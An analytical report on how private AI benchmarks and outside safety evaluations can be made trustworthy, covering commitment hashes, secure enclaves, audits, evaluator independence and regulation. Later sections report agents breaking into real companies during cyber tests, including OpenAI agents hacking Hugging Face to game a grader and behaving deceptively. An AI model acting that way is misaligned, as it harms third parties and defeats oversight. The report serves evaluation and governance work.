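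*Continual-ARC* (2026), a test of learning over many tasks, shows how an owner can match a private set of tasks to a public one. Its makers started with 98 candidates for one private set and dropped six whose solutions also fitted existing public tasks. GPT-6 Luna scored 3.7 to 5.6 points higher on the remaining 92 than on the public tasks, so they chose 50 of the 92 that removed the difference.

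ARC Prize has an unusually good check on quality. At least two members of the public independently solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, which makes a wrong reference answer unlikely. Few owners of a legal test could afford to have two more lawyers repeat every memo. An outside academic panel reviews ARC Prize's methods and security but not individual results. ARC Prize publishes the names of its donors, who include AI laboratories. It spends at most $10,000 on a semi-private run. It runs each test only once, so its scores don't show how much results would vary between runs.

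### Exams that stay sealed until the day

In March 2026, Cruz and Aji proposed keeping tasks secret only until models have taken the test. Nobody has yet run their "LLM Olympiad", which is modelled on international school olympiads.

The organisers would first publish the rules, time limits and scoring method and invite people to submit tasks. A committee would choose and check the tasks, then seal them. Developers would submit a frozen model, or commit to a fixed version of a closed one, without even knowing what kinds of task to expect. The organisers would run every entry with the same harness and publish the tasks, graders and code afterwards. Cruz and Aji's timetable adds up to about 13–18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of testing, and the tasks would become public two to four weeks after the results.

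This removes some of the usual problems with private tests. A developer can't submit 27 variants and keep the best, because it enters once, before any scores exist. If tasks leak through a closed model's servers during the exam, the leak does little harm, since everyone will have them within weeks. Once the tasks are public, outsiders can look for mistakes while people still care about the results, whereas the errors in FrontierMath stayed hidden for a year and a half.

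Cruz and Aji cite two experiments with GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, to show that both secrecy and error-checking matter. In one, researchers wrote a new set of problems in the same style, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%. In the other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original problems, but after researchers corrected the faulty problems, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude.

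Closed models remain the weak point because the organisers can't see what happens behind the developer's interface. The developer promises not to change the model during the exam, and repeating a few questions would reveal some changes. Cruz and Aji accept that this check would not reveal hidden tools or a switch to another model, so they want to report results for closed models separately, as less certain.

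The other problem is that each exam uses up its tasks. Short text questions are cheap to replace, but vendors charge $200–2,000 for a professional task, so 500 of those would cost $100,000 to $1 million for a single exam. Scores from different years would also come from different tasks, so the organisers would have to rerun older tasks to measure how much models had improved. The committee couldn't safely publish tasks about pathogens or working software attacks. For security-sensitive tasks, Cruz and Aji suggest delaying publication or removing the dangerous details.

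### A test run by its contributors

Wohnig and colleagues propose spreading the committee's work over a large community. Their scheme, PeerBench, has a working prototype. A contributor with verified credentials writes a private test and a program to score it, and registers a digital fingerprint of both. A central server has all registered models take the test, and at least three reviewers rate its quality from −1 to 2. The server publishes the test when newer ones replace it, along with the models' answers, the scores and the reviews. In the full scheme, participants would also pay a deposit and lose it for misconduct.

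Each test's weight in a model's overall score is

$$w=\max\{0,\;0.7\,q+0.3\min(2,\;\rho/100)\}$$

where $q$ is the reviewers' average rating and $\rho$ is the contributor's reputation, which grows with every well-rated test. A perfect test from a newcomer with no reputation gets a weight of 1.4. A test rated 0 still gets 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200, so a prolific contributor's poor tests continue to count. Wohnig and colleagues say that the formula is open to change.

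A more serious weakness is that a reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings follow the consensus, and reviewers can see one another's ratings of the same test. A mathematician who notices a wrong reference answer that everyone else has missed will lose standing by disagreeing. The audits of SWE-bench suggest that such faults are easy to miss, so a scheme like this should reward people for finding them.

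PeerBench also protects its tasks less well than its principles require. Wohnig and colleagues want models to run in a sealed, supervised setting, but the prototype sends questions to the developers' own servers. A developer could keep the questions and train its next model on them before they are retired. The prototype prioritizes instant scores, but the scheme could prevent this by testing all registered models at once on unseen tasks and publishing those tasks immediately. Developers would then have to wait for the next round to test a new model, and scores from different rounds would be harder to compare.

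Outsiders have to trust that the contributors won't sell their tests and that the server's operator will record results honestly. Wohnig and colleagues suggest a neutral host, such as the American standards agency NIST or the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and would pay for the work through modest fees and public funding.

### A fingerprint published in advance

PeerBench and the Olympiad use a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit string for a file of any size. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

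Before the test, the owner publishes

$$h=H(r\,\|\,T)$$

where $T$ is the file of tasks and answers, $r$ is a long random number joined to it, and $H$ is the hash function. After the test, the owner reveals $T$ and $r$, and anyone can recalculate $h$. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone could hash the possible versions of a short answer and see which one matched. Cruz and Aji would hash an encrypted archive instead, which has the same effect.

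A matching hash proves that the owner did not change the tasks after seeing the models' answers, but not that the tasks are any good. If Epoch AI had published a hash of FrontierMath in 2024, it would still have matched in May 2026, despite the wrong answers in the file. A hash also doesn't show who has read the file or trained on it. An owner could publish hashes of ten versions and later reveal only the one that favoured a particular model, so readers need to know how many hashes the owner published.

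A test consists of more than its tasks. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for models that operate a computer screen, proposes tying each private result to fixed versions of the data, code, prompts and judging model. An auditor who gained access later would then know exactly what to rerun.

### Running a test that neither side can read

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a closed model without showing the tasks to its developer or the weights to the evaluator. The method uses a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key kept inside the chip, so even the company that owns the computer can't read the contents.

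The enclave also calculates a hash of the software it is running and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for. Anyone about to send secret files can compare this signed hash with that of the software they agreed to. The test then has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares the tasks and any scoring code.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
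3. Both ask the enclave for its signed hash and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can supply a mock model or mock tasks for the other to practise with.
5. Both upload their files and code, and may black out secret parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code. The software guarantees that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
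7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google DeepMind model, on a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from a reserve held by MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, an institute for independent AI evaluation, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private test on the same model. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data.

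The paper puts the extra computing at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article about the H100. Trask and colleagues don't report the model's scores or a measurement of the extra computing from their own trial. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

The trial also fell short of the full design. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open components would have taken too much engineering. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran alongside its prompts, and the check on approved functions did not cover all of that code. AVERI knowingly accepted these gaps. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source code.

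The enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chip makers not conspiring against the user. In this trial, AVERI was trying to keep its prompts from Google, which also supplied most of the protection. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and signed the report on what software was running. The prompts were probably much safer than they would have been on Google's ordinary servers, but the evidence would be stronger if a different company had provided the cloud. Half of the paper's 30 authors also list Google as an affiliation.

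A set of prompts is much simpler than an office environment. To test a model on a customer database, the evaluator would also have to run the database, the tools and the grader inside the enclave. The largest models also need many connected processors. Trask and colleagues plan to work on larger systems.

Secrecy on both sides also has a drawback. A developer whose model fails a double-blind test can't inspect the tasks for faults the way OpenAI did with SWE-bench Pro, so someone else has to.

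### What a random audit can show

An owner can invite an independent auditor to inspect a random sample of tasks under a confidentiality agreement. If a share $q$ of the tasks is flawed, the chance that $n$ random draws include no flawed task is

$$(1-q)^n$$

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If a private benchmark had the same share of broken tasks, the chance that ten randomly drawn tasks would include none of them would be $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%.

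| Tasks inspected | Chance of missing every flaw if 30% are flawed | If 10% are flawed | If 5% are flawed | Upper limit on the flawed share if the auditor finds none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 35% | 60% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 4.2% | 21% | 9.5% |
| 60 | Almost zero | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 0.003% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

Inspecting ten tasks is usually enough to expose a very bad benchmark, but showing that a benchmark is good takes more. If an auditor inspects 60 tasks and finds no flaws, the flawed share is below about 5% with 95% confidence. If the auditor finds 18 flawed tasks among the 60, the share is probably between 20% and 43%, which is enough to distrust the scores but too wide a range to correct them.

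The calculation assumes random draws, but an owner who picks the sample can pick good tasks. To prevent this, the owner could publish a separate hash for every task and then use a public source of random numbers, such as a later lottery draw, to choose which tasks the auditor sees. The hashes would prove that the owner hadn't repaired or replaced those tasks in the meantime. Wohnig and colleagues similarly use public randomness to choose which parts of a live test reviewers may see.

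The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every flaw in the tasks inspected, which is harder to guarantee. At least 16% of SWE-bench Verified had serious faults even though engineers had reviewed every task. If an auditor notices a share $d$ of the flaws, the chance of a clean result becomes $(1-dq)^n$. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an auditor who notices half of the flaws would still find none in ten draws about 20% of the time. For the same auditor, a clean result on sixty tasks would show only that the flawed share is below about 10%.

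Such an audit would not be very expensive. If three experts each spent two hours on each of 60 tasks, at $200 an hour, it would cost $72,000. The tasks would stay secret unless one of the experts leaked them. An audit on this scale could help explain why models score so much lower on the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro than on the public part.

### A candid report on a sealed benchmark

Without an audit, readers depend on what a test's owner chooses to disclose. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) disclose a great deal in *IB²*. They work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and they compared eleven commercial systems on 128 private tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. They are keeping the tasks secret but plan to release the method, the checking software, invented sample tasks and the data behind the paper's tables.

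They first state that their employer, Iterate, has an interest in the result because it competes with some of the companies it ranked. None of its own products appears in the ranking, but they point out that this doesn't remove the bias, because Iterate built the tasks while testing those products. They did not notify the other companies or offer them a chance to reply. Iterate paid the full $245.99 cost of running the models.

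Stenstrom and colleagues held back about 30% of each group of tasks to check later whether the test had become too easy, but they used up this reserve in the comparison. Their results suggest that four of the seven groups no longer separate the best systems, and they have no unseen tasks left to confirm this. A hash locks the tasks and reference answers, and any change requires a new version number, although an Iterate employee is responsible for enforcing this.

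They also treat the top nine systems as one group. The top two are 0.97 points apart, and the 95% range for that gap is −2.13 to 4.26. The lowest-ranked system, built from two GLM models, lost points partly because it surrounded 23 correctly formatted answers with extra text that the grader did not allow, so a more tolerant grader might have scored it higher. They withhold the name of one hosting company, whose terms forbid benchmarking, and acknowledge that readers can't reproduce that result.

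Stenstrom and colleagues call their private tasks "unfalsifiable by the reader" and write that ARC Prize and Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards both disclose more. These admissions help readers decide which results to ignore, but they don't show whether the reference answers are right, which an audit could. The benchmark has only 128 tasks, so if an auditor checked 60 at random and found no flaws, readers could be 95% confident that at most four of the 128 were flawed, provided the auditor could recognise every flaw. Two independent reviewers are due to check the reference answers before the next full version.

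### Practice on similar tasks

None of these designs stops a developer from buying training tasks that resemble the test. In Mercor's experiments with APEX-Agents, a sealed exam or a secure enclave could have shown that no benchmark task had entered the training data, but it could not have shown how much of the gain came from familiarity with Mercor's style.

The same uncertainty affects ARC-AGI-3, despite its hidden games. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not explained Claude Opus 5's large gain on that benchmark, and it considered targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning plausible causes. There is no evidence that Anthropic bought imitations of the games, but if it had, the private set would still have been secret and the comparison with the public set might have looked normal.

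The Olympiad offers the best partial defence against developers buying practice tasks that resemble the test, because they don't know which kinds to buy. A laboratory that has bought tasks in 30 fields may still have practised something close to the test. School olympiads forbid the people who write the problems from training contestants. Cruz and Aji turn this into a rule that task authors may not enter models, but the rule doesn't stop vendors from supplying training tasks to those who do. A vendor could write sealed tasks for the exam and sell similar ones to several of the laboratories taking it, and only the purchase records would show this.

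## Safety tests by hired evaluators, and what the law lets outsiders see

Laboratories also test whether their models are dangerous, for example whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. They run many of these tests themselves and ask outside evaluators to run others. An outside evaluator should be more independent than the laboratory's own staff, but the laboratory usually chooses the evaluator, decides how much it may see, and has a say in what it publishes.

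### How a laboratory commissions a safety test

The laboratory and the evaluator first agree on which danger to examine and which version of the model to test. The evaluator usually supplies the environment, which for a cyber test may be a simulated network belonging to fictional companies. The laboratory supplies the model, sometimes with safeguards switched off so the test can measure its full abilities. It may also let the evaluator read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The evaluator then reports privately to the laboratory, and the two agree on what to publish.

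These terms vary a lot by type of evaluator. Irregular is an Israeli startup that tests models for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that developed Inspect.

| | Irregular | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Commercial work | Donations and a small EU contract | The British government |
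| What outsiders can see of its tests | General descriptions | Many of its methods and reports | Inspect, other software and some reports |
| Who decides what to publish | Mostly the client, judging by the 2026 breaches | METR, but companies can remove their own non-public information | AISI, which depends on voluntary access from developers |

METR, a nonprofit, accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier laboratories, but it does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a lot. AISI, a government institute, is one of METR's donors, so the two are not entirely separate.

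METR's independence has grown over time. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was done under non-disclosure agreements and should not count as an audit. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four had the right to approve the public report. But each could remove its own non-public information, or leave the project at any point before approving that information, without anyone announcing its departure.

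METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. A reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. A firm that depends on the companies for its income might find it harder than METR did to publish such admissions.

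Evaluators can test open-weight models without depending on the developer for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, and METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three examined models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

An evaluator with good access also keeps secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know whose unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Readers have to trust conclusions whose evidence they can't see. When METR reviewed part of a risk report from Anthropic, it received answers to more than two dozen questions, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes a heavy reliance on non-public evidence, including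 internal test suites. AVERI also gave Google the results of its double-blind test of Gemini in confidence, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments, not private evaluators, can test for some national-security dangers, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. It also promised "publicly accountable evaluations", which is hard to reconcile with keeping that knowledge secret. As a compromise, AISI publishes software instead of its most sensitive tests. In June 2026, it released further parts of its research software to go with Inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs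 Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

### One fault at Irregular, four companies' announcements

In May 2026, Irregular was testing how well a Gemini model could attack computer systems by having it try to obtain information from an invented company. The test was supposed to run offline, but someone had switched on an internet connection by mistake, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays reports from the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal. A real company happened to have the same name as the invented one, and the model broke into its service. In two other runs, it entered the systems of two more companies. Google told the Journal that the model stopped each time once it identified the systems as real.

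In a similar case at Meta, a spokesperson told CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the company's Muse Spark model access to the internet, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular added that the model had not broken out of a sandbox. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left test systems connected to the internet while OpenAI's models had been told they were in a simulation.

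| Whose test | When models reached real systems | When the developer or tester knew | When the public knew | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's, of Google's model | May | Google: late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| Irregular's, of Meta's model | May or July; accounts differ | Meta: late July | 5 August | The Information |
| AISI's, of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | 25–28 July | AISI: 28 July | 4 August | AISI |

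Constantin dates all the incidents to May, while TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* (2026) places Meta's and Anthropic's in July. Irregular told reporters that it had notified all the laboratories involved in late July. It is less clear when Irregular found out. According to the Guardian, Irregular went to Google after learning that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, which suggests that this news prompted it to check its old tests. If so, nobody had noticed the Gemini breaches for about two months.

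Several accounts also attribute the Hugging Face break-in to Irregular's tests. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, a Reuters report, distinguishes the two incidents. In Irregular's tests, a person had left the internet connection open, but in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet themselves during OpenAI's evaluation.

Secrecy about the tasks may have made Irregular's mistake harder to catch. An outside reviewer with a list of the invented companies could have searched for each name and found that one belonged to a real company. But Irregular could have done the same, and the open connection would still have allowed the other two breaches.

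Secrecy about the incidents did more harm to public understanding. For seven weeks after Irregular told Google, the public didn't know that the fault had affected a fourth company. Constantin points out that four laboratories losing control of their models would be alarming news about what models can do, whereas one badly configured environment is mainly a problem with a supplier. A public notice from Irregular in July would have made clear that the incidents came from one badly configured environment, without revealing any tasks.

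Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to disclose the breaches publicly because they had caused no harm. Google also didn't regard them as a sign of misaligned goals, since the model had stopped. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google made sure the affected companies knew, and that a spokesperson said Google had notified the authorities. But Google hasn't identified the model, so people who rely on its safety results can't tell which published results, if any, came from the faulty environment.

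AISI's incident shows that an evaluator with fairly open methods can also lose control of a test. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI identified no real-world harm. Unlike Irregular, it had connected the agents to the internet on purpose.

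AISI published its *Incident Report* and a full technical report a week after the discovery. The technical report covers AISI's own decisions as well as the models' behaviour. According to a summary of it by the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had disabled some safeguards and had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Other testers can use that information to change their own instructions. AISI did not need a client's approval to publish, although it had its own reputation to protect.

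Irregular has promised a white paper on running cyber tests safely, and Meta a full account of its case. In a longer statement published in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* (2026), Irregular argued that more capable models need more sophisticated and more carefully controlled environments, and that the incidents show why testing matters. Both points are reasonable, but they also apply to the testers, whose environments outsiders rarely get to inspect.

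### What METR could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Hundreds of agents that should have been isolated from one another began to cooperate and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were operating under reduced safeguards and were driven mainly by an unreleased research model. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate.

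METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could describe these terms and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation, and it stated that OpenAI had not.

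A few weeks earlier, METR had described what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI provided only part of what METR described.

| What METR wanted for such investigations | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 unredacted transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
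| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a private report that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. If METR had come only for the planned two days, its report would have relied on the smaller set. To check how much was still missing from the larger one, METR drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each. It concluded that it now had more than 90% of the relevant activity.

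The investigation also corrected OpenAI's initial public account, which said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the grader worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained those answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never added that check.

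Faulty tasks and a misunderstood grader therefore contributed to a real attack, as well as spoiling a score. METR found this by reading what the agents had written while they worked. The scores alone would not have revealed it, and neither would the benchmark's paper, because OpenAI's version differed from the published description.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its findings. Most of the transcripts were so long that the team had to rely on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but couldn't rule them out. It found ordinary mistakes and worried that the analysis described the attackers' deceptive behaviour too charitably.

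OpenAI also allowed the public report to quote only 30 passages from the agents' raw reasoning, while METR's private version had over 100. METR paraphrased some of the others, so readers probably lost some detail but no major finding. The restrictions on scope matter more, because METR could not assess whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work or whether the company had handled its own investigation well.

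A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, criticized OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has by law. METR was more positive and called the investigation an excellent precedent. Both views seem fair, because OpenAI allowed far more scrutiny than the public has seen in the Gemini case but could have refused any of it.

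### What the rules make visible, and to whom

Laws could give outsiders access that doesn't depend on a laboratory's goodwill, but most rules so far give methods and detailed results to regulators and only conclusions to the public.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What officials or auditors can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Test methods and results; officials may also test a model themselves | A general summary of the training data |
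| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Detailed safety reports with sample attempts | Shortened versions, where these help to reduce serious risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Reports of serious incidents | Safety plans and summaries |
| White House accord | Voluntary and unenforceable | A company's internal controls | Whatever the company or its auditor releases |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and hand it to the EU's AI Office on request. For the most powerful models, the documentation must describe how the developer tested the model, including the criteria, measures and results. The European Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Officials must protect trade secrets, so the public sees little of this material.

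The Act requires developers to publish one document, a summary of the content used for training. The summary can describe broad collections of data without revealing any task or grader, so it is unlikely to show that a company bought 2,000 tasks from the maker of a benchmark.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes into more detail about safety tests. Developers don't have to sign it, and Meta refused to. Those that sign must give the AI Office a safety report on each of their most powerful models, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and pass on any reports those evaluators are free to share.

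Five random samples can reveal a very bad test, but they would miss every fault about 17% of the time if 30% of the tasks were broken, and 59% of the time if 10% were. The samples' inputs and outputs also do not necessarily include the grader, and without it a reader could not have found the SWE-bench test that required `get_annotation`. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would help more to ask for the grader as well.

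The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them. The state dropped that requirement when it rewrote much of the law to resemble California's SB 53. The new version relies mainly on safety plans and summaries that developers publish, and on incident reports that they must send to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Because the law aims at catastrophic harm, developers might not have to report a breach like Google's, which the company said hurt nobody.

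California's legislature considered two bills about evaluators. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in court. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and let people report auditors for misconduct. A public register would make it easier to see who is checking whom. Neither approach would by itself show outsiders the test tasks. A certifier could examine them on the public's behalf, but if it competed for developers' business, it would face the same commercial pressure as any other firm they hire.

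The federal approach is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that broke these commitments would face no legal penalty. An auditor with full access could learn who supplied the tests and whether anyone had checked them.

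The government has also kept its own testing rules private. In August, officials discussed with the laboratories a voluntary framework for cybersecurity tests but had not published it, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. They told developers that the framework would exempt open-weight models, which independent researchers can already test without permission. The unpublished rules would therefore apply only to closed models.

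### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and Anthropic committed to doing so on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

An embedded evaluator could have helped in the Hugging Face case. METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack and saw only the records that OpenAI collected for it. Someone already on site might have noticed the impossible tasks, or asked to use the research model before OpenAI restricted access to it. An embedded evaluator could also compare the training tasks a laboratory buys with the benchmarks on which it reports scores, if the agreement covers training as well as safety.

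Working inside a company could also make evaluators less independent, because they would depend on the company for daily access and get to know the people whose work they judge. A useful agreement would specify who chooses the evaluators, whether the company can end the arrangement, and what the evaluators may publish without its approval. The terms for ending the arrangement matter because, in METR's earlier pilot, any of the four companies could have left without the public knowing. A short public notice of each withdrawal would reveal no trade secret.

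The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has tried to set common terms. Its standard, AEF-1, covers minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access, and openness about both. A shared standard gives evaluators a stronger position in negotiations, because a laboratory that wants to call a test independent has to accept the same conditions from every member. AEF-1 deals with the relationship between evaluator and developer rather than the quality of the test, so an evaluator could meet the standard and still use a flawed private test.

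### What laboratories fear from disclosure

Some of the laboratories' reasons for secrecy are hard to dispute. A published attack task could help an attacker, and a report may name other companies whose weaknesses are not yet public. METR left some search terms out of its report for that reason. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to limit quotations from its models' raw reasoning, because the quotations could help competitors understand how it trains the models.

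METR takes seriously another of their concerns, that fewer companies will invite investigators if doing so brings worse publicity than refusing. METR considered this when it negotiated redactions with OpenAI, though it stands by its conclusions. The Google case partly supports this concern. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their incidents voluntarily and faced calls to halt development, while Google stayed silent and avoided most of that criticism until September.

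A voluntary system can't easily remove this incentive, which is the best argument for requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident. Required reports need not be fully public. METR has suggested sharing the most sensitive information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a machine-written summary in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*.

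Much of what outsiders need to know is less sensitive than the tasks themselves. A laboratory could publish who built a safety test, who paid for it, which model it tested, whether the environment had internet access, and whether anyone independent had checked the grader. In Irregular's case, a requirement to confirm before each test whether the environment had internet access might also have led someone to notice the open connection.
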